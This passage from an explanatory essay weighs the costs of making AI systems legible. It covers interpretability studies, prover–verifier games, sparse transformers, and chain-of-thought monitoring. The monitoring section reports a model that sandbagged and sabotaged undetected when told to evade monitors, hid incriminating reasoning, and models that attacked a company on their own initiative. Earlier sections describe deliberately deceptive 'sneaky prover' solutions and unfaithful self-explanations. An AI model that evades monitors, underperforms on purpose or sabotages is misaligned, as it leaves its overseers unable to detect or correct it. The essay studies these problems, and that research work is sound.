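The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using a school identity:

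cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

For these two angles, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 2/7 of a turn. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The score is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

With modulus 7, one wave is enough to find the answer, but only by a small margin. Adding a second wave, which goes round the circle twice as fast, makes the choice clearer:

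| Possible answer | First wave | Second wave | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With modulus 113, the best wrong answer on a single wave would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The real network used five waves, which go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and only the right answer is at the peak of all five.

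The researchers tested this account by changing the network. A formula with only the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. When they replaced the scores with the formula, the network's error on new sums fell. Removing any one of the five waves increased the error significantly, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The part of the scores that the five waves didn't explain was therefore making the network slightly less accurate, and may have been left over from memorising.

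The researchers also found that the waves were already forming inside the network between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the error on new sums hardly changed. Testing from outside could not have shown this. The sudden improvement came later, when training removed the memorised answers. The researchers still had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

This explanation passes most of Naur's test, since people can predict what the network will do and replace its parts with a formula. But it took a lot of manual work, and it may not apply to the next network trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a different mechanism for the same sums. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm to cover the variants. If the proposal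 is right, people might explain a whole family of networks at once, as they did with Lion-K.

Modular multiplication took longer to explain than addition. In February 2024, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reported that a network trained to multiply used all the frequencies about equally, which made its method look more complicated than the one for addition. The paper did not attempt a full account. In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* showed that the complexity came from the mathematical tool used to analyse the network. With a tool suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stood out again.

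The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. With modulus 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying 5 by 4 modulo 7 means adding their exponents, 5 and 4, to get 9. The exponents repeat every six steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, and the table gives 6, which is the correct remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The explanation took more than two years longer than the first attempt, although the network was tiny and people already understood its counterpart for addition. A design that looks opaque may be simple in the right coordinates, but people cannot predict from this how long it will take to find them.

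### Tracing language models

A language model's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic. They trained new units, called features, to imitate the neurons' combined output, with only a few features active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name.

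The researchers could then graph which features influenced which others for a single prompt. When they gave a small model the phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group led to features for producing their first letters, and those led to the completed acronym.

The largest replacement model for this 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded the easiest cases by keeping only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. For a single prompt, they could make the graph match the original model's output exactly by adding error terms, which stand for whatever the features miss. Their completeness score, which measures how much of the important influence in a graph comes from features instead of error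 terms, was 0.80 for one representative graph. A stricter score, which gives more credit to unbroken explanations, was 0.61.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. People therefore have to prune it before they can read it, and lose part of the explanation. The researchers pruned the graph for another acronym to several sizes:

| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness |
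| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

They also checked whether the graphs predicted the effect of disabling a feature in the original model. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same change in both models, the results were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each layer after that. The graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to attend to. When they applied the method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it gave them a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

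Claude's method for ordinary addition is messier than the small network's. When Claude adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the answer, while others act like table entries recording that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together these favour 95. The researchers describe several overlapping rules of thumb rather than a single procedure, so a short explanation of the whole may not exist.

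People can account for more of a model's behaviour if they look at one narrow task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched models with up to 8 billion weights for small circuits, the parts of a network that do a particular job. It measured each circuit's faithfulness, where a score of 1 means roughly that the circuit does as well as the full model. The circuits scored between 0.60 and 1.06 on the tasks used to find them, but between −0.47 and 0.55 on other tasks.

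In Llama, one of the larger models, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but only 0.04 on a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. When half the prompts came from each task, the search returned one circuit of the same size that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on the other task. Someone who didn't know the prompts were mixed might have taken this circuit for a single mechanism. A high score shows that a circuit can reproduce the behaviour, but people may still describe the circuit wrongly.

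These percentages measure different things, and none measures how much of a language model's whole behaviour people understand. The 95% figure for the modular addition network covers every input the network can receive. The results for language models cover selected prompts or a few short tasks.

### Explanations written by AI systems

Researchers hope that AI systems can take over explaining designs, since systems that produce designs faster might also explain them faster. *AI Finds A Way* notes that models can now justify their actions in English and suggests that this may speed up human learning. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* cites Collin Burns's argument that methods for finding concepts without human labels should scale to superhuman systems. That study is a small example of automated explanation, although people still had to interpret what the search found.

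Programs already do much of the routine work of circuit tracing. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces which neurons affected an answer, records what each one responds to and influences, groups them, and writes a description of each group. People did the grouping and much of the labelling by hand in Ameisen and colleagues' method.

Checking whether such descriptions are right is harder. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an AI system that explains the roles of a model's components in a given task, comparing its explanations with those of human experts on six published tasks. The system appeared competitive, but it may have remembered the published answers from its training or made an informed guess. The experts' explanations were also sometimes subjective or incomplete, so a correct new finding could count as a mistake. And comparing only final answers does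 not show how the system reached them.

The paper proposes a test that needs no expert answer. If an explanation assigns two components the same role, swapping them should make little difference to the model's behaviour. A computer can run the test on a circuit that nobody has studied. The test can expose a false grouping, but two components could be interchangeable even if the description of their shared role is wrong.

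Asking a model to explain its own answer would take even less work. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer, but there have long been reasons to doubt that it does. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that a trivial change to a prompt could make a model give two directly contradictory explanations, at least one of which must have been false. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, so it can give the reason a person would give whether or not that reason affected its answer.

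*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a better result. In one of its tests, a model reads a patient's record, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a related patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. If, for example, the second model predicted 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them, the explanations would have removed 9 of its 30 errors.

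Explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study. A model's own explanations also contained information that an outside observer did not have, which suggests that they were more than plausible guesses about its behaviour. This is evidence that self-explanations are useful on average, but any particular one may still be unreliable.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar test to people. Human participants and AI judges both predict a model's answers before and after reading its explanations. The human test matters for legibility because an AI judge may use details in an explanation that a person would miss.

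### Testing an explanation by its predictions

An explanation can be fluent, useful on average, and still false. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans mainly because of an applicant's postcode, but the explanation given for its refusals is low income. Many people in the affected postcodes do have low incomes, so the explanation would help someone predict most refusals. It would fail for a wealthy applicant from one of those postcodes, and a prediction test would catch the error only if it included cases like that.

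Researchers who can examine a network's internals can compare its written reasoning with its computation, as well as comparing its answers. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this with circuit tracing. The method might reveal that the bank's model used a postcode that its written reasoning left out. But a circuit graph is also an approximation, so a mismatch could mean that the graph is wrong and the written reasoning is right.

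Changing something inside the model gives stronger evidence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether language models plan their rhymes in advance. Their account made two falsifiable claims, that the model represented the rhyming word before writing it and that this representation affected which word it wrote. The first might be true by chance, or because the word was already a likely continuation. A fluent description cannot establish the second, which requires an experiment.

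*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this approach into three general tests. A circuit should perform as well as the full model, the model should fail at the task without it, and the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. The five waves in the modular addition network do well on all three. The formula performed better than the original network, removing all five waves reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and removing any one made its performance worse.

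The delivery company could test an explanation of its van routine in the same way. Suppose an AI system produces the explanation that the routine draws its boundaries to keep vans from crossing the river during rush hour. If that explanation is right, the boundaries should move when engineers remove rush-hour traffic from the data, but not when they change something unrelated, such as parcel size. Engineers could run both experiments without putting a van on the road. If removing the traffic did not move the boundaries, the company would know that even a sensible-sounding explanation was wrong or incomplete.

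A computer can run thousands of these tests, so checking explanations could become faster along with writing them. Choosing the tests is harder. AI-written explanations should be tested with the kind of deliberate search for failures that exposed KataGo's weakness. A different system should preferably run that search, because the one that wrote an explanation might overlook the same problems when testing it.

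Passing the tests also doesn't make an explanation legible to people. Ameisen and colleagues remark that perhaps one day it will be enough for features to be interpretable to AI systems. Those systems might then predict, repair and modify a design that no person could follow. This could be enough to keep the delivery company's vans running, but its engineers would depend on one opaque system to maintain another.

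## Experiments that measure the cost of legibility up front

The delivery company could avoid that dependence by asking from the start for a routine that its engineers can follow. In the earlier calculation, such a routine was worth a tenth less than the opaque one, but that number was only an illustration. Researchers have measured actual losses from requiring legibility in risk scores, solutions to maths problems, small language models and the reasoning that AI systems write down as they work.

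### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Many developers keep an opaque model and add a simpler one that imitates its answers and so seems to explain them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to this for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she argued that developers should build models that people can understand directly, usually by limiting the models' form. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one in ten of its decisions, and the person affected can't tell which.

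Rudin calls it a myth that legible models must be less accurate. Her evidence comes mainly from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a meaningful feature, such as age or number of arrests. In one example, a list of three rules was as accurate on records from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three.

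A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

The researcher sets *λ*, which determines how much accuracy to trade for legibility. If *λ* is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 34% of cases and an eight-rule list 31%. With the penalty for length, their totals are 0.37 and 0.39, so the program chooses the shorter list.

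A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

However, matching COMPAS doesn't show that three rules can match the best opaque model machine learning could produce, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods also predicted arrests about as well as interpretable ones. Perhaps nobody can predict arrests very accurately from these records, in which case a complicated model would add little accuracy.

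Her work on New York City's electrical grid is more persuasive. She and her colleagues predicted failures from repair tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they compared differed by at most 1%. Because the researchers could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen. Correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Their most accurate models were sparse, with only a few meaningful inputs. Legibility therefore did not reduce accuracy, and may have increased it.

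Legibility did take labour, because someone who knows the field has to decide what would make a model understandable there and prepare suitable inputs. Many organisations have no analyst trained to do this. Finding the best short list of rules is also computationally hard, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. Rudin thinks this effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or hospital. She suggests that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. These reports would give the public a measured legibility tax for each system.

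One objection is that images and language have no meaningful columns, since the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a person's number of prior arrests. Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data and accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The experiments on language models below support the objection because they showed losses.

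The trade-off between legibility and performance also varies between structured problems. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) tested programs that choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. In this field, a plan is legible if an observer can work out the goal from the actions. For example, a driver might take a slightly longer road because it makes the destination obvious sooner. The researchers could always make plans more legible by making them longer, but the gain depended strongly on the domain and was hard to predict. In some domains, adding loops of actions raised the legibility score without limit. Repeatedly circling a block would probably not make a driver's destination clearer to an observer, so the score is an imperfect guide to what people understand.

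### Prover–verifier games

People may not be able to follow a language model's written solution to a problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible.

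OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models. They had the most trouble with problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

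Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, estimates whether they are correct. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions until it tends to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover in two roles. As a helpful prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a sneaky prover it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.
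3. They add the prover's new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier on it, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem. Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 2, 4, 5 and 9. The average is 5, so the last solution is 4 points above average. A helpful prover gets +4 for it if it is correct and −4 if it is wrong, while a sneaky prover gets the opposite. The other three solutions score no higher than average, so each gets −1. A prover therefore gets a positive reward only if it convinces the verifier, and a helpful prover loses more reward for a convincing mistake than for an unconvincing one.

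The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover made an error that a hurried reader could easily miss. It multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and got 75.

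By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and many more of the solutions were right. But the prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Waiting longer would not close this gap.

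The method also needs a verifier of the right size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions, while a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. Developers need training problems with known answers, which they may not have for a new kind of design.

Kirchner and colleagues thought the loss they measured might be too high because they had used one piece of text both to work out the answer and to justify it to a reader. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification.

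Kim and Lee tried this with smaller open models. They trained a solver for accuracy, then a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's final answer, and did on 99.8% of test problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
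| Solver alone | 57.0% |

The gap almost disappeared, but training the translator and running it on every solution took extra computing and labour. The comparison may make the translator look better than it is, because the ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say that this could have caused much of the prover's loss. They also ran no tests with people. The translated solutions looked shorter and better organised, but nobody has shown that people judge them more accurately.

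Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if the reasoning differs. When the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, a faithful translation is an argument for the wrong answer. The reader can check that argument, which may be enough for a maths problem, but doesn't learn how the solver works.

Both studies use "legibility tax" to mean the accuracy a model loses when its output has to be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues attribute the idea to Jan Leike, who worked on their experiment. But *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) doesn't use the phrase, and instead divides the burden of making an AI system behave as people intend into lost performance, development effort and time to deployment. The broader definition of legibility tax given earlier, which includes labour and delay, is therefore closer to Leike's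 list than to the two studies' definition.

Leike also proposes measuring lost performance in a common unit, the extra computing a model would need to make up for it. If a model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer to match an untaxed model, the tax is 100%. Neither prover–verifier study reports its loss this way, so a buyer can't tell whether a few more attempts would have recovered the lost accuracy.

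### Language models with few connections

A readable solution doesn't make the model that wrote it easier to understand. In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to many others, and the model can spread one concept across many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by studying a replacement model that approximates the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead changed the original model, training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

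After every training step, a program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, which in effect removed those connections. When a neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept across many places, so training tends to put it in one or two.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every other part of the model frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on that circuit.

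One circuit determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections, so a person can check every connection. Early in the network, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another records which kind it was. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the place where the text ends, so the model writes the matching mark.

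A second circuit determines whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 items of text give an average of 0.2, but among 40 items they give only 0.05. When the researchers tested longer lists, the model wrongly predicted one closing bracket instead of two, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The legible model had let them predict a failure in opaque models that tests on short lists would not have revealed.

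This approach had three major drawbacks. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen because they seemed simple. Among models of the same total size, those with more weights set to zero were worse at predicting code. The models are also, in the researchers' words, "extremely inefficient to train and deploy".

The training method gives a rough idea of the inefficiency, because the program calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. At the sparsest setting, it calculates about 1,000 updates for each weight it keeps. This ratio doesn't measure the extra computing needed for equal ability, since a surviving weight may contribute more than a typical weight in an ordinary model. But the ratio is large enough that a developer can't expect to close the gap with a few per cent more computing.

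Some of the performance loss shrank with size. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both better at predicting code and easier to interpret. They have not managed to sustain this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the leading ones, so for now legibility brings a lasting gap in performance as well as extra computation.

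Researchers have suggested using a sparse model to help explain an ordinary one. In preliminary experiments, they trained the two together with "bridges" that convert the activity of one into that of the other at each layer. If this works on large models, a company could run the more efficient ordinary model and study its sparse partner, but it would still be explaining an opaque design after the fact.

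*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of single weights in two sparse models and two ordinary ones. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. The same weight can take part in many circuits, so explaining weights individually could save researchers from starting again for each task.

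### Written reasoning that people can monitor

Today's leading models are not sparse, but many of them reason in words. Before answering, they write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back as they continue. A person or another AI system can also read these steps to look for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls this opportunity fragile because developers could lose it by changing how they train or build models.

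*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that monitoring has a different requirement from faithfulness. Whenever a model carries out a harmful action that needs reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the text in a form the monitor can read.

The text must also contain information that the monitor can't get from the model's actions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 test runs. If a monitor catches 70 cases from the actions alone and 90 when it can also read the reasoning, the reasoning adds 20 detections. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this added information as one of five conditions for monitoring to work, and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. A single test score might not show which condition had failed.

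One drawback of requiring readable reasoning is that developers give up some more efficient designs. In a looped transformer, some layers feed their output back into themselves several times before the model outputs anything. The model does more reasoning per word, but people can't read the repeated steps. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. On those figures, a developer who refuses to use loops needs two to ten times as much computing for the same performance.

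It is less clear whether models gain anything from writing unreadable text. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* examined 14 models and found that many often wrote passages that people could hardly follow, especially on harder questions. When a model received only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply. Yet among many answers to the same question, those with more illegible reasoning were no more likely to be right. A model may depend on the text it has written, even if readable text would work as well. If so, training a model to keep its text readable might reduce its accuracy only slightly, though a direct test would have to train the same model with and without that requirement.

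Developers also pay for monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all use of Astra for misaligned behaviour with external tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no amount. Monitoring can be valuable, however. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

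In the same overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, a technical safety report, as saying that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the model both without interfering and while pushing it to evade monitoring. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths.

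When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, succeeding 60.9% of the time compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

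OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring if the monitor detected misbehaviour equally well in both models, but some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its written reasoning if the monitor partly relied on that.

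The loops in part of Astra's network may not explain the decline. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company limited their use to keep the reasoning legible, and he expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on such changes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several of these reasons. Developers may train a model to satisfy the monitor, or accidentally let its reasoning affect its grades, and either can teach it to write harmless-looking text. The paper adds a third reason, a reward that fails to capture what the developers want. A company could therefore pay for the extra computing needed to avoid loops and still lose monitorability.

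### How the costs compare

The measurements use different units, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Legible product | Main kind of cost | Measured size | With more work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and sparse models for tabular data | Labour | No clear loss of accuracy | Better search programs made short rule lists practical |
| Checkable maths solutions | Lasting performance gap | Half of the accuracy gain | Almost no gap with a separate translator, but extra computing |
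| Sparse language models | Computing, labour and a lasting performance gap | A researcher-day per simple circuit | Larger models helped, up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Readable chains of thought | Computing | Two to ten times as much as with loops, plus monitoring | Monitorability fell from Sol to Astra |

The maths results can be used directly in the van calculation, where *g* was the share of the improvement that a legible substitute loses. For Kirchner and colleagues' prover, *g* is about 0.5. In Kim and Lee's experiment, training raised the solver's accuracy by 47.4 percentage points. The ordinary game lost 34.7 of those points and the translator lost 0.1, so the translator reduces *g* from 0.73 to about 0.002, by far the largest reduction in the table.

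None of these experiments found that delay was the main drawback. Any delay might still shrink with practice, as it did for a related kind of training. Leike says OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions well, but by 2022 it could do similar work in three months because it could reuse data and code.

The translator keeps the overhead of legibility low by providing only a limited form of it. It gives people an argument they can check, but doesn't explain how the solver found its answer. Sparse transformers do reveal how a model works, but no one has yet made their overhead low. A translator also wouldn't solve the monitoring problem, because a model that planned sabotage could pass along a harmless answer, and the translator would write a clear justification for it. For the vans, a translator could produce a schedule that a dispatcher can check against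 the drivers' hours and the list of parcels, but it wouldn't help the engineers repair the routine.

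## What medicine, aviation and AI rules require before use

A dispatcher who can check the van schedule without knowing how the routine produced it is in much the same position as a doctor who prescribes modafinil. Doctors know what the drug does and how much to give, but nobody has established how it works, and regulators approved it anyway. Aviation regulators would not approve flight software without an explanation of how it works. Legislators and AI companies are now working out how much explanation to require for AI systems.

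### Drugs with no known mechanism

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved modafinil, under the brand name Provigil, to help people with narcolepsy stay awake. Its label includes the sentence "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." US law requires a manufacturer to show that a drug is safe and to provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that it works. The manufacturer does not have to explain why the drug works, but labelling rules require it to disclose when the mechanism is unknown. Zittrain's balance sheet of intellectual debt would record such gaps in understanding across society.

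The FDA did require other kinds of knowledge about modafinil. The label recommends 200 milligrams a day for most patients and half the usual dose for people with severe liver disease, because the liver breaks the drug down. It also warns that modafinil can make hormonal contraceptives less effective. Researchers can't explain the drug's main effect, but they know enough about how the body processes it to predict some of the problems it will cause.

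Aspirin is the usual example of an explanation that came late, but the length of the delay depends on which dates one uses. Charles Gerhardt made an impure version of acetylsalicylic acid, the drug's active ingredient, in 1853. It became a usable drug in 1897, when Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure and stable form. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Zittrain's date of 1995 probably refers to work that showed the structure of the enzyme aspirin blocks, with part of the aspirin molecule attached to it. Counting from 1897, the delay was 74 years for the basic mechanism and 98 for the molecular detail.

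### London's argument for tested accuracy

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used drugs like these to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load because engineers know nearly all the relevant physics. Medical knowledge of causes is much less complete, so London thinks the result of a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment.

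London gives examples of plausible theories that harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The people who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. London also points out that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and that half of those that reach the last stage of testing fail there.

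Doctors' judgement is opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses draws on experience that colleagues can't inspect, and may later give a reason that had little to do with the decision. Researchers can at least test a computer model on thousands of cases and measure whether a change improves it.

Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer. An opaque model finds 95 of them and a legible one finds 90. Choosing the legible model means missing five more cancers, which is justified only if its legibility prevents at least as much harm in some other way. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of such a benefit. Rudin favours legible models for high-stakes decisions, partly because she doubts that they would be less accurate.

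London also reinterprets the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. He says the model correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. He would approve a model only for the decisions it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He would test it on several datasets, compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, and keep auditing it afterwards.

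This is a fair reading, but someone still had to notice that the model was predicting the wrong thing. Caruana and colleagues noticed by inspecting another model that they could read. A trial that sent patients home based on the opaque model's predictions would have revealed the same problem, but only by harming asthma patients.

How much explainability matters depends partly on whether a doctor can overrule the system. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

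### Why trials can replace an explanation

London's argument suits drugs because a drug stays the same after the trial and human bodies change slowly. Antibiotics are a partial exception, since bacteria can evolve resistance to them. AI systems are more like antibiotics, because a developer can update the model, and even an unchanged model may start to receive different data.

In drug trials, unlike in ordinary testing, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. If the groups then fare differently by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. A trial can therefore show that a drug works without any theory of how it works.

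Clinical trials can't rule out rare harms. None of the 4,264 adults in modafinil's trials developed a serious rash. If the true risk per person is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, or 0.07% here. The trials were therefore compatible with as many as 700 cases per million users. After approval, doctors reported rare life-threatening rashes in adults, and the label now includes a warning about them.

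Dose limits keep patients within the range that researchers tested. Software has no direct equivalent of a dose, but a company can limit what a system may do, how many people it affects and how quickly. The delivery company could run its routine on five vans before running it on 500.

Surveillance after approval works best when harm appears in one patient at a time, doctors can recognise it, and the manufacturer can withdraw the drug. Even then it can be slow. Researchers studying aspirin had found that the enzyme it blocks has two forms, one of which protects the stomach. Merck designed the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block mainly the other form, and the FDA approved it in 1999. That year, pharmacologists who had studied the mechanism warned that such drugs might promote blood clots. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks,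 strokes and similar events among people taking it.

Rofecoxib supports part of each side's case. People understood its mechanism better than modafinil's, and it still did more harm. But knowing the mechanism gave researchers reason to suspect the danger five years before the drug was withdrawn, the kind of early warning Zittrain expects from a theory.

### Traceable code in aviation

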